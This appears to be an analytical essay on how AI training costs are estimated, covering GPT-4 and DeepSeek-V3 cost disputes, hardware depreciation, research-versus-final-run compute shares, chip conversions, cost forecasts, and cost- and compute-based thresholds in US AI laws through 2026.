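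Those inputs give 54 to 60 million A100-hours, which would cost $54 million to $60 million at $1 an hour. Reaching $63 million would take 105 days, or an MFU of 30 percent. This is a small discrepancy for a leaked estimate. The hourly price matters more, and $1 was low even by SemiAnalysis's own standards. Six months earlier, its *The AI Brick Wall* had put the cost of training a trillion-parameter model at about $300 million for roughly three months on 100,000 A100s, or about $1.40 per A100-hour.

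The run used 25,000 A100s for 95 days, or 57 million A100-hours. At the $0.69 per A100-hour calculated above, that comes to $39 million, compared with Cottier and colleagues' published estimate of $40 million. Buying 25,000 A100s with their servers and network at $30,600 each would cost $765 million, compared with Cottier and colleagues' figure of $800 million. The run used up only about 5 percent of the purchase price because it lasted about a quarter of a year and the hardware had already lost 43 percent of its value.

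Other estimates fall in between. Stanford HAI's estimate of $78 million works out to $1.37 per A100-hour. *On the workflow, opportunities and challenges of developing foundation model in geophysics* (2025) uses the same 57 million hours but prices them at $3.93 each, close to Amazon's on-demand price at the time, and gets $224 million.

*Report on Frontier Model Training*, a 2023 essay, defines cost as what a company needs to spend to create the model. It counts the full purchase price of the hardware plus about a year of salaries, power and other expenses, for a total of roughly half a billion dollars.

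| Estimate for GPT-4 | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million | Value the hardware lost during the final run, plus electricity | Cottier and colleagues |
| $63 million | Renting for the final run at about $1 per A100-hour | SemiAnalysis, via The Decoder |
| $78 million | Renting for the final run at cloud prices, adjusted for inflation | Stanford HAI |
| $224 million | Renting for the final run at $3.93 per A100-hour | The geophysics paper |
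| About $500 million | Buying the hardware, plus about a year of other expenses | *Report on Frontier Model Training* |
| $800 million | Buying the hardware | Cottier and colleagues |

The estimate for hardware plus expenses is lower than the one for hardware alone because the two use different multipliers to get from chip price to cluster cost. Both start from about $15,000 per A100. The essay assumes that GPUs make up 70 percent of the cost of a cluster, so it multiplies the chip price by 1.43, while Cottier and colleagues multiply it by 2.04. They based the server part of their multiplier on NVIDIA's own DGX servers. They note that another design, the HGX, is better suited to large custom clusters, but they found little information on its price. The $800 million estimate may therefore be somewhat high.

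The essay argues for counting the whole purchase because nobody can rent 25,000 GPUs for only three months. The low hourly rates are available only on contracts lasting several years, which the essay compares to mortgages. At $1 an hour, a three-year contract for 25,000 A100s costs $657 million, not much less than buying them.

A commenter objected that the company also uses the chips for other work. If it buys 25,000 A100s for $375 million and spends six months on testing, three on training and nine on serving customers, then making the model accounts for only half the price, or $188 million. The essay's author replied that this was the decision they were least confident in, but that resale value is hard to estimate and depends on whether AI turns out to be profitable.

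Both are right because they measure different things. The $500 million to $800 million range estimates the capital a newcomer would need to train a model like GPT-4. The $40 million figure, perhaps with an allowance for interest and idle time, estimates the resources the final run consumed. The best guesses at a bill for the chip time at a bulk rate are $63 million and $78 million. A customer with no bargaining power would have paid $224 million, but OpenAI had bargaining power.

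OpenAI may not have paid any of these amounts. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI still didn't own significant amounts of computing hardware in 2024, and Microsoft owned the data centers it used. The $40 million is therefore closer to Microsoft's cost of providing the chips than to what OpenAI paid for them.

### Do the 2026 rents undermine the depreciation rate?

Cottier and colleagues assume that an old GPU loses value as fast as new ones improve. They therefore base their depreciation rate of 0.14 orders of magnitude a year (90 percent range 0.10 to 0.18) on how fast new GPUs have improved in 32-bit performance per dollar, not on the prices of used GPUs.

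A100 prices have fallen more slowly than the assumed rate. At that rate, a $15,000 chip from 2020 would be worth about $7,900 two years later, but Cottier and colleagues' own data include a sale price of $12,500 in 2022. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024), a paper on training models with university budgets, lists a quote of $19,000 for an A100 in September 2024. These are probably prices for new chips, some with more memory, so a used one would have sold for less. They are still far above the $3,700 that the rate implies for autumn 2024.

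Rents in 2026 are stronger evidence. By the table above, an A100 with its server and network was worth about $4,000 in November 2026. At Silicon Data's price of $1.64 an hour, renting it out around the clock would bring in $14,400 a year. The owner would have to pay for power, space and staff, and might not rent out every hour, but nobody would sell the machine for $4,000. The A100 also has several years of paid work left. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave has signed contracts for A100s that run into 2029.

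The chips don't seem to be wearing out either. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites records from a university cluster that replaced 0.36 percent of its 448 A100s a year. Google retired its last P100s, an older NVIDIA chip, nine years after launch, and they still worked. This supports Cottier and colleagues' decision to ignore hardware failures, but it doesn't show how fast the chips become obsolete.

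Investors have also argued about how fast AI chips lose value. In 2025 the short seller Michael Burry accused large technology companies of inflating their profits by writing off AI chips too slowly, and 정 cited the rise in H100 rents as evidence against that claim. One year of high rents doesn't settle the question, and rents were falling again in late November. But for the A100 over its first six years, a depreciation rate of 0.14 looks too fast.

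The depreciation rate matters less for old estimates than one might expect, because its two effects partly cancel. A faster rate means the hardware loses a larger share of its value during the run, but also that it was worth less when the run began. Cottier and colleagues found that a rate of 0.10 lowered their estimates by 15 percent on average and a rate of 0.18 raised them by 10 percent. For hardware more than about three years old, a faster rate lowers the estimated cost.

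If the true rate for the A100 were 0.05, an A100 with its share of the cluster would be worth about $14,900 in November 2026, which fits the rents much better. GPT-4's amortized cost would fall from $40 million to about $22 million. So if the method is wrong in the way the rents suggest, its ownership estimates are too high, and the gap between them and the rental estimates is too small.

High rents also raise the cost of using a chip you own, because training a model on it means giving up the rent that someone else would have paid. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*, SpaceX rents out part of its data center capacity to outside customers, including Anthropic and Google. For a company that could do this, a training run in 2026 costs roughly the market rent, regardless of the cost recorded in its accounts. The gap between rental and ownership estimates is also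 larger than the usual factor of two. For an A100 in November 2026, the rental price of $1.64 is about eight times the amortized cost of $0.20.

### Experiments, failed runs and smaller models

Before a final run, developers train smaller models, compare designs and throw away attempts that don't work. To include this, Cottier and colleagues multiplied the computation in the final run by a factor with a 90 percent range of 1.2 to 4 and a median of 2.2. They based it on four pieces of evidence:

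- OpenAI's smaller versions of GPT-3 took 4.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 14 percent as much as the largest. The factor for GPT-3 must be at least 1.14, and is almost certainly higher because this leaves out failures and other experiments.
- BigScience used about 63 percent of BLOOM's computation on smaller models, which implies a factor of 2.7. The final run's 37 percent share of the project's energy gives the same result.
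- The developers of OPT-175B put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run.
- One estimate for all of Meta's AI infrastructure gives one unit of experiments for every two of training, a factor of 1.5. But "training" there includes some tuning and retraining.

The upper end of 4 is a judgment that a developer might need several large experiments first.

Touvron and colleagues estimated that they used 2,048 A100s for about five months to develop the LLaMA models, which is about 7.5 million A100-hours. The hours in their table for the four released models add up to only 1.77 million.

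Their energy figure for the same period gives a different total. They reported 2,638 megawatt-hours, which at 400 watts per GPU plus 10 percent overhead is 6.0 million A100-hours, or about four months on 2,048 GPUs. They may have rounded up the project's length or allowed for idle time. Depending on which total is used, development took 3.4 to 4.2 times the A100-hours in the table.

For the 65B model alone, the ratio is 5.9 to 7.3, well above Cottier and colleagues' range. That comparison is slightly unfair, since Meta also released the smaller models and people used them. At $2.50 per GPU-hour, renting the cluster for the whole project would have cost $15 million to $19 million, compared with an estimated $2.6 million for the 65B run and $4.4 million for all four runs. A newcomer who wanted to repeat the research, and not just the final training runs, should plan for $15 million to $19 million.

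### Staff

Cottier and colleagues also estimated what developers paid researchers and engineers for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. With equity included, staff made up 29 to 49 percent of the total development cost, hardware 47 to 64 percent and energy 2 to 6 percent. Without equity, the staff portion drops to 19 to 33 percent.

Payroll data was not available, so the staff cost estimates are based on the number of contributors listed on each paper. They assume that a typical contributor spent 20 percent of their time on the model and that a full-time year cost a median of $330,000. GPT-4 lists 284 contributors, which at these medians is equivalent to about 57 full-time staff costing $19 million a year. The medians come from wide ranges, such as 5 to 80 percent for the share of a contributor's time.

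The 49 percent staff share is for Gemini Ultra. Cottier and colleagues consider it unusually high because Google's cheap chips lower the hardware share and the Gemini paper lists 941 contributors, many of whom may have done very little.

OpenAI's budget gives a rough check. Leaked projections for 2022, quoted in *Report on Frontier Model Training*, show $416 million for computing and data, $89 million for staff and $39 million for other expenses. Staff made up 16 percent of the total, slightly below the low end of Cottier and colleagues' range excluding employees' shares. That is reasonably close, given that the budget covers the whole company and OpenAI paid a cloud company for its computing instead of bearing only the amortized cost.

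For GPT-4, Cottier and colleagues put the amortized hardware cost of the whole development process at $90 million, compared with $40 million for hardware and energy in the final run alone. If hardware was 47 to 64 percent of the total, developing GPT-4 cost between $140 million and $190 million. Stanford HAI cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that GPT-4 cost over $100 million to train. His figure may include experiments or staff, so it doesn't prove that estimates for the final run are too low, as people sometimes claim, and it can't be used to choose between the estimates of $40 million and $78 million.

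Even these totals don't cover the purchase of training data or the data center itself, and the staff figures exclude the people who run it.

### DeepSeek-V3 and the $5.576 million

The best-known argument about what a training cost includes concerned DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024 by DeepSeek, a Chinese company that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer. The model was trained on H800s, a version of the H100 that NVIDIA made for China under US export rules, with the same computing power but slower connections between chips. The "DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report" gives 2.788 million H800-hours for the full training and prices them at an assumed $2 each, for a total of $5.576 million.

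The paper was clear about the limits of this figure. In a passage quoted by Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, DeepSeek described it as covering only the official training, "excluding the costs associated with prior research and ablation experiments". (An ablation experiment removes one part of a design to see how much it contributes.)

At first, people mostly read the number as a training cost. Willison wrote in December 2024 that it was now possible to train a model near the 2024 frontier for less than $6 million. By late January 2025, "$6M" was a headline, and many readers took it as the price of building such a model from scratch. This led to a story, described in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), that DeepSeek was so efficient that AI companies had already built too much computing power and no longer needed more.

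SemiAnalysis called DeepSeek's $6 million training figure wrong, and compared it to quoting one line of a product's bill of materials as the cost of the whole product. The figure left out the cost of owning the hardware and the cost of research, such as the several months a team spent developing an important way to reduce the memory a model needs while generating text. SemiAnalysis was confident that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware in its history, and estimated that its servers cost about $1.6 billion in total, plus $944 million to operate.

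These larger numbers are no better as estimates of DeepSeek-V3's cost, because they describe a stock of about 50,000 GPUs that DeepSeek shared with High-Flyer. The two companies used it for trading and serving customers as well as research. Comparing $1.6 billion with $5.576 million is like comparing the $800 million for GPT-4's hardware with the $40 million for its final run. Patel and colleagues also described the $6 million as the GPU cost of pre-training, but the 2.788 million hours include later phases of training.

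DeepSeek can be defended on the grounds that it gave a fair figure for the final run and labeled it correctly. Interconnects had written that the cited numbers were "not yet true", but added a note that this mostly referred to the public reaction, since DeepSeek had stated what the figure excluded. heise online's *DeepSeek*, a press report correcting the impression that the cost was so low, also quoted the company's caveat.

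DeepSeek's figure of 2.788 million H800-hours looks believable, although some people doubted it, as *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes. At 250 billion operations per token, training on 14.8 trillion tokens takes 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Over that many hours, each H800 would have averaged 369 TFLOP/s, or 37 percent of its 16-bit peak. DeepSeek did part of the work in an 8-bit format with a higher peak, so the run didn't need to be especially efficient. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) got about 2.5 million GPU-hours from general formulas, though it priced them at only $2.9 million.

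The $2 price is also reasonable, since it matches what Epoch AI calls the general industry trend for an H100-hour. But Patel and colleagues reported that DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centers, so the resulting total is a hypothetical rental bill, like the LLaMA estimates, not money DeepSeek paid a cloud company.

A fair comparison uses another model's final run. Meta reported 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B, which at $2 an hour would cost $62 million, 11 times DeepSeek's figure (Willison made the comparison in hours). The two models trained on almost the same amount of text, so most of that gap comes from Llama needing roughly ten times as many operations per token. DeepSeek saved mainly through the model's design, not by getting ten times as much out of each chip.

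I think DeepSeek's figure was accurate for what it covered, and most of the dispute came from comparing it with other companies' total spending. Patel and colleagues partly did this too, arguing that Anthropic wouldn't have had to raise billions if the tens of millions of dollars it spent training Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been all it needed. That is a good reason not to treat the cost of any final training run as the cost of a company's research, but it applies to Anthropic's figure as much as to DeepSeek's.

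Some developers have since tried to avoid this problem. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models, cites DeepSeek's $5.576 million as an example of the usual single dollar figure, and instead describes how long each stage took. It does put the cost of training the 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, assuming $2 per H100-hour. That figure mostly reflects applying a recipe the team had already found, and leaves out research ideas that could have made the project much longer.

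In one of the later stages, the Olmo team trained four versions at once, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, to choose the learning rate, a single setting that controls how much the parameters change at each step. Those runs used about 37,000 GPU-hours, or $74,000. Another stage needed only about 18 hours of computing but took several days because the cluster was unstable.

### How companies divided their compute in 2024 and 2025

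Cottier and colleagues' factor of 1.2 to 4 is based on models from 2020 to 2022. Newer evidence suggests that final training runs have become a much smaller share of the total, at least when the total includes all of a company's research spending.

Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and another $1.8 billion on serving its models. Only about $500 million of the $5 billion went to the final training runs of models that OpenAI released, and GPT-4.5 probably accounts for most of that. Epoch AI assumed that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. The middle of those ranges gives about $390 million, and combining them with the logarithm method gives roughly $200 million to $750 million. The upper figure would be 15 percent of the $5 billion.

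The $5 billion figure is uncertain. It comes from press reports on documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The reports gave $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI took that to mean two years and doubled the $1 billion. Without the doubling, final runs would be about 12 percent of the total instead of 10, so the conclusion doesn't depend on that assumption.

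Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their computing costs when they went public in January 2026. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared these costs with estimates of the cost of training the models the companies had released. They calculated the estimates with the cost identity, assuming utilization of 15 to 35 percent for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per GPU-hour.

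| Company | Spending on R&D compute | Share for final runs | Total as a multiple of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to autumn 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8 |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final run could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share would be about 12 percent. Z.ai's spending figure covers only fees to outside computing providers, so its true share is probably a little lower than the table shows.

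All three multiples are above the range of 1.2 to 4, but that range is meant to cover only the work behind one model. A company's research budget pays for models it never releases, for generating training data and for ideas it may use only years later. The multiples are also based on money instead of operations. They would be smaller in FLOP, because experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run does. For a single model, I would still start from Cottier and colleagues' range, but the top half now seems more likely than the bottom.

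Denain and Wu also considered whether companies behind the frontier can skip some exploration by copying what has worked for others. MiniMax's higher share fits this idea, but Z.ai's doesn't, and three companies are too few to settle the question. It matters for DeepSeek because the company could learn from larger rivals' published work in 2024. If DeepSeek's spending had followed the same pattern as these three companies', the $5.576 million final run would correspond to $25 million to $58 million of research computing, which is far more than the headline figure of January 2025 but far less than the $1.6 billion cited against it.

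## Newer chips, forecasts and laws built on training costs

Few developers starting a large run in 2026 would choose A100s. To price a run on H100s, an estimator can multiply the H100-hours by an H100 price. Conversion between chips matters when the estimator is comparing a new run with an old one, or has hours for one chip and a price for another.

### Converting between chips

The simplest way to convert H100-hours to A100-hours is to compare the chips' peak speeds. NVIDIA lists a peak of 989 TFLOP/s in dense 16-bit arithmetic for the fastest version of the H100, which is 3.17 times the A100's 312. An H100-hour would therefore be worth 3.17 A100-hours if both chips reached the same fraction of their peak.

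In practice the H100 tends to reach a smaller fraction. The speedup that Databricks measured for MPT-30B was only 2.44. Multiplying 3.17 by the ratio of the run's utilization on the two chips, 35/46, gives 2.41, so lower utilization explains practically the whole gap. The general conversion is:

> A100-hours = new chip's hours × (new chip's peak × its utilization) / (312 × A100 utilization)

This is partly because NVIDIA didn't speed up every part of the chip equally. The H100's memory is about 1.6 times as fast as the 80 GB A100's, and its links to other chips in the same server are 1.5 times as fast, so the arithmetic circuits spend more of their time waiting for data. The software was also new. Databricks had just received its first 256 H100s and expected the speedup to grow as the software matured.

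The 2.44 ratio comes from one measurement, which may not compare like with like. The team lengthened the context from 2,000 to 8,000 tokens for the part of the run that used H100s, and the announcement doesn't make clear whether the comparison used the same context length for both chips. The ratio is also for 16-bit training. The H100 supports an 8-bit format that the A100 lacks, with twice the peak speed of 16-bit, but in June 2023 MosaicML was still checking whether models trained that way were as good.

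For later chips, converting to A100-hours by peak speed and by achieved speed can give even more different results. NVIDIA's B300 has a 16-bit peak about 7.2 times the A100's. But the Beam model's developers reported 21 percent utilization on the B300, against 40 percent for a typical A100 run, which makes a B300-hour worth only 3.8 A100-hours. Beam's low utilization may have more to do with that model than with the chip, so an estimator should look for a measured speed on a similar model before using either number.

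### When the dearer chip is cheaper

A faster chip makes a training run cheaper if its speed goes up by a larger factor than its price. In June 2023 MosaicML charged $2.50 an hour for an A100 and $5.00 for an H100. The H100 was twice the price but 2.44 times as fast, so the same training cost 18 percent less on H100s. An estimate based on the ratio of the chips' peak speeds, 3.17, would have given a saving of 37 percent.

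At those A100 prices, the H100 was the cheaper choice below $6.10 an hour. A customer who relied on peak speeds would have put the limit at $7.92. At $7.00 an hour, that customer would have expected the H100 to save 12 percent but would have paid 15 percent more.

Some developers would pay more anyway to finish the run sooner. The first trillion tokens of MPT-30B, about 350,000 A100-hours, would take 57 days on 256 A100s and 23 days on 256 H100s.

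### H100-equivalents and Llama 3

Epoch AI often measures stocks of chips in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same combined peak speed. An A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100. The unit works well for totaling the chips in a data center or a year of sales, where nobody knows how efficiently the owners will use the hardware.

Converting A100-hours to H100-equivalents works less well for estimating the hours of a particular run. LLaMA-65B's 1.02 million A100-hours convert to 323,000 H100-equivalent hours, but at the speedup measured for MPT-30B, real H100s would need 419,000 hours for the same training. A cost estimate based on the smaller number would be 23 percent too low.

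Comparing hours on different chips without any conversion causes a larger error. Meta reported 1.02 million A100-hours for LLaMA-65B and 30.84 million H100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B. Because an H100 does more computation per hour than an A100, the thirtyfold increase in hours understates the increase in compute.

| Conversion | A100-hours for Llama 3.1 405B | Multiple of LLaMA-65B |
|---|---|---|
| None (reading H100-hours as A100-hours) | 31 million | 30 |
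| Measured speedup of 2.44 | 75 million | 74 |
| Peak ratio of 3.17 | 98 million | 96 |
| Training compute, at LLaMA-65B's speed | 71 million | 69 |

The last row is the best comparison because it doesn't depend on the H100. Training Llama 3.1 405B on 15.6 trillion tokens took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, and the row shows how many A100-hours that would take at the 149 TFLOP/s Meta achieved for LLaMA-65B. Converting with the measured speedup gives a result within 7 percent of that figure. Converting with the peak ratio gives one 38 percent too high, because effective utilization was about 35 percent in the larger run and 48 percent for LLaMA-65B.

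### Forecasts of what training will cost

A forecast of training costs needs a starting cost and a growth rate. In the 2020 draft report *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Ajeya Cotra estimated when "transformative" AI, with effects comparable to the industrial revolution's, might arrive. To do this, Cotra estimated how much computation training such a model might take and when a developer could afford it. Cotra assumed that the largest training run would cost $1 billion by 2025, that this amount would then double every two years until it reached about 1 percent of the largest economy's output, and that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years.

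With those two rates, the amount of computation a developer can afford doubles about every 1.1 years. If Cotra's starting price per operation was too high by a factor of two, every forecast date before spending reaches its limit is about 1.1 years too late. That error is small for a forecast covering decades, and far smaller than the uncertainty about how much computation is needed. The assumed fall in price may matter more in the long run, because rental prices haven't followed it closely.

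In 2018, OpenAI found that the computation used in the largest AI training runs was doubling every 3.4 months, or growing by a factor of 11.5 a year. In *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser extrapolated that trend to argue that cost, chip supply and engineering difficulties would end it.

The arithmetic supports them. If training runs had grown at that rate after a $4.6 million run in 2020, and prices had not changed, the largest run in late 2026 would have cost about as much as the annual output of the United States. Growth did slow, although spending on training has continued to rise quickly.

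Cottier and colleagues measured the growth in training costs by fitting a line to the costs of 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. They found that costs had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90 percent range of 2.0 to 2.9. Starting from GPT-4's amortized cost of $40 million, they projected that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

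The growth rate depends on which models are included. Without those trained on Google's TPUs, costs grew about threefold a year. The trend line explains only 58 percent of the variation in the logarithm of cost, so an individual model's cost can be far from the trend.

### Why a steady bias moves the date

A constant bias leaves the growth rate intact, but if the estimates are too high, the series crosses any fixed dollar amount too early. The size of the shift is:

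> shift in years = ln(bias) / ln(annual growth factor)

With costs growing 2.4 times a year, a twofold bias moves the date by about nine and a half months. Slower growth makes the shift larger. If costs doubled every two years, as Cotra assumed for the period after 2025, the same bias would move the date by two years.

The table applies this to the $1 billion mark. All rows start from GPT-4's publication in March 2023.

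| Cost of GPT-4 | Annual growth | Date the trend reaches $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $40 million, the published ownership estimate | 2.4 | November 2026 |
| $40 million | 2.0 | November 2027 |
| $40 million | 2.9 | March 2026 |
| $22 million, if chips lose value more slowly | 2.4 | July 2027 |
| $78 million, renting at cloud prices | 2.5 | December 2025 |
| $800 million, buying the hardware | 2.5 | June 2023 |

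Uncertainty in the growth rate moves the projected date of the first billion-dollar training run by about 20 months in total, and switching from the ownership estimate to the rental estimate moves it by 11. Counting the whole purchase price puts the date more than three years earlier, so such a forecast is hard to interpret without knowing which cost it uses. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that developers would spend close to $1 billion on a single run that year. Cottier and colleagues took that as an amortized cost and noted that it was ahead of their trend, but it would be much less surprising as a purchase cost.

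Their trend, in which costs grow 2.4 times a year, puts the largest training run at about $460 million at the end of 2025, roughly half of Cotra's figure for that year. By the start of 2030, the trend gives about $14 billion, while Cotra's assumptions give about $6 billion.

### What the 2026 figures add

By 2026, whole companies' spending was rising faster than this trend. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic's spending on computing was growing about fourfold a year in November 2026, and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

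These totals include spending on experiments and serving customers, so they can't be compared directly with the cost of final training runs, but they make the $1 billion forecast look affordable. If half of Anthropic's $10 billion went to research, and a tenth of that to final runs (about OpenAI's share in 2024), final runs would have cost $500 million in one quarter. Both fractions are guesses for Anthropic, and the money could have gone to several smaller runs.

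If the purchase cost of the hardware used for the most expensive training run grew 2.5 times a year from $800 million, it would reach about $26 billion at the start of 2027. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs $38 billion up front, including the building, which the purchase estimates leave out. The trend is therefore at least plausible if a developer uses most of one such site for a single model.

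### $100 million at cloud prices

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill to make developers guard against catastrophic harm from their models, used rental prices in its test for which models it covered. The bill's text, archived in AGORA's collection of AI laws as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a model trained with more than 10^26 operations if their cost exceeded $100 million, "calculated using the average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training". Developers were to reasonably assess that cost. For a model made by fine-tuning a covered one, the thresholds were 3 × 10^25 operations and $10 million.

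A newly trained model had to meet both tests to be covered, so the dollar test could only exempt models. Supporters presented it as protection for smaller companies. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* said the one thing to know was that a developer spending less than these amounts had little to worry about, unless it rented out a very large computing cluster.

The bill would have raised the dollar amounts with inflation each year from 2026. A state agency could have changed the number of operations from 2027, but Inside Global Tech pointed out that it could not have changed the dollar threshold. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing among other things that smaller, specialized models could be just as dangerous as the most expensive ones.

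New York's legislature used a similar test in the RAISE Act. An early New York State Senate version defined compute cost as the cost of "training a model" at average market prices in the United States. The version that passed in June 2025, New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), changed this to the cost of the "final training run" at "average published market prices".

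Counting only the final run lowers the estimate, because it leaves out experiments and failed attempts. Using published prices raises it, because they exclude the discounts that large customers negotiate in private. A developer that paid $60 million under a private contract could therefore have had a compute cost of more than $100 million for legal purposes.

### One run on both sides of the line

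Training a model with slightly more than 10^26 operations takes 57 million H100-hours at 50 percent utilization, which is good but achievable. A one-year H100 contract cost $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026.

- A run starting in October 2025 costs $97 million and falls below the $100 million line.
- The same run starting in March 2026 costs $134 million and falls above it.

A GPU shortage would have brought the model under the law, even though its capabilities and any risk it poses are the same in both cases.

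The type of price matters even more than the date. At SemiAnalysis's composite index price of $2.80 in November 2025, the first run would have cost $160 million. A developer could have argued for the contract price under California's wording, which mentions only market prices. It would have been harder to argue in New York that private contracts count as published prices. Neither text specified whether the average should include hyperscalers or give more weight to providers with more customers.

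Laws based on training costs also favor efficient developers. At 30 percent utilization, the October 2025 run would have needed 95 million H100-hours and cost $162 million. Two companies could train equally capable models with the same number of operations, and only the one with worse software would be covered.

The New York text had another dollar limit that didn't depend on operations. A model trained to imitate a frontier model, through a technique called knowledge distillation, counted as a frontier model itself if its compute cost more than $5 million. A distilled model that needed 2.788 million chip-hours, as DeepSeek-V3 did, would have cost $5.6 million at $2.00 an hour and $4.7 million at $1.70.

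### What stands in late 2026

New York's RAISE Act no longer contains either $100 million test. The governor signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating changes, and a second law repealed and replaced the original article in March 2026, as the New York State Senate's text shows. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) notes that the replacement removed both the dollar threshold and the rule on distillation. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a summary by the law firm Wiley.

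| Law or bill | Which models | Which developers have the main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million at cloud prices | Any that trained such a model | Vetoed |
| RAISE Act as passed in 2025, New York | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million at published cloud prices | Over $100 million in total compute costs for such models | Replaced |
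| RAISE Act as amended, New York | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Transparency in Frontier AI Act, California | Over 10^26 operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Enacted September 2025 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 version, federal | Over 10^26 operations | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in development spending over three years | Not enacted, since revised |

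The California and New York laws both count later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as the original training run, toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. The definitions published by the California Department of Technology and the New York State Senate are nearly identical on this point. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

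*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that three federal bills, including a revised FRONTIER Act, were still before Congress in early December.

### Dollars or operations?

The best argument for a cost test is that computation gets cheaper. In November 2026, a training run of 10^26 operations on H100s at 40 percent utilization took 70 million H100-hours and cost about $218 million at the index price of $3.10 an hour. A $100 million cost test would have exempted hardly anyone at that price, since the run costs less than that only if an H100-hour falls below $1.42. But if the cost of computation halves every two and a half years, the same run will cost less than $100 million by about autumn 2029, or earlier on newer chips.

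Many more developers could then train such models. An article on JD Supra cites a projection of about 30 models above 10^26 operations by 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. A dollar test would exclude the cheaper ones without any action by the legislature. Without one, someone has to raise the threshold, which is partly why California's Department of Technology has to review the definitions every year.

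A lower threshold causes the problem sooner. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported that in October 2026 the investor David Sacks objected to a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations because it would eventually cover startups. At the prices above, that many operations cost $22 million, which a well-funded startup can already afford.

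A drop in training cost may not be a good reason to exempt a model from a law. If models trained with more than 10^26 operations are dangerous, they are still dangerous when they cost $50 million to train, and more people can then make them. A fixed dollar threshold also doesn't rise with the cost of the largest training runs. $100 million was two and a half times the amortized cost of GPT-4's final run, but if the trend continues, it will be about a tenth of the cost of the largest run at the start of 2027.

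An operations test is much easier to apply. A developer can calculate the number of operations before training from the parameter and token counts, without choosing a price or predicting utilization. An outsider who knows those two counts gets nearly the same answer, and the result doesn't change if the run moves to another cloud company.

A legal threshold of 10^26 operations still leaves some room for argument. If a model needs 0.8 × 10^26 operations but its developer saves memory by repeating the forward pass, the chips perform 1.07 × 10^26. The definitions don't mention repeated operations, so the model could be above or below the threshold depending on how a court reads "computing power". SB 1047 had a similar gap. Its definition of a computing cluster required a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second, but the text in AGORA doesn't specify a number format. Reaching that maximum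 takes about 101,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak or 51,000 at their 8-bit peak.

These ambiguities are smaller than those in the cost test, and a regulator could settle each in a sentence. Fixing the cost test would mean choosing an official price index, and published indexes differ by 20 percent or more in the same month. The number of operations is therefore a better measure than cost for deciding which models to cover.

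Financial measures are more useful for deciding which developers should have the heaviest duties. The state laws use revenue, which can miss a company that has raised billions of dollars but sold nothing. Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains that New York's legislators first chose compute costs because most AI developers didn't yet have much revenue.

The July version of the federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), set thresholds that combined a company's revenue with its actual spending on AI development, however the company accounts for that spending. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay on the bill, describes this as a way to cover laboratories with modest revenue and enormous spending. Developers in a second tier, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in development spending, would have had to hire independent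 organizations to assess their safety measures. Officials could have raised all these thresholds by regulation, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).

A company can apply this kind of cost test by adding up what it paid, without estimating GPU-hours or a market price. The test also covers far more than one training run. If final runs take 10 to 23 percent of spending, which was their share of research computing at the three companies with available figures, $1 billion over three years corresponds to $100 million to $230 million in final runs. Because of the revenue condition, a laboratory that spent $1 billion but earned less than $50 million would still have stayed out of the upper tiers.
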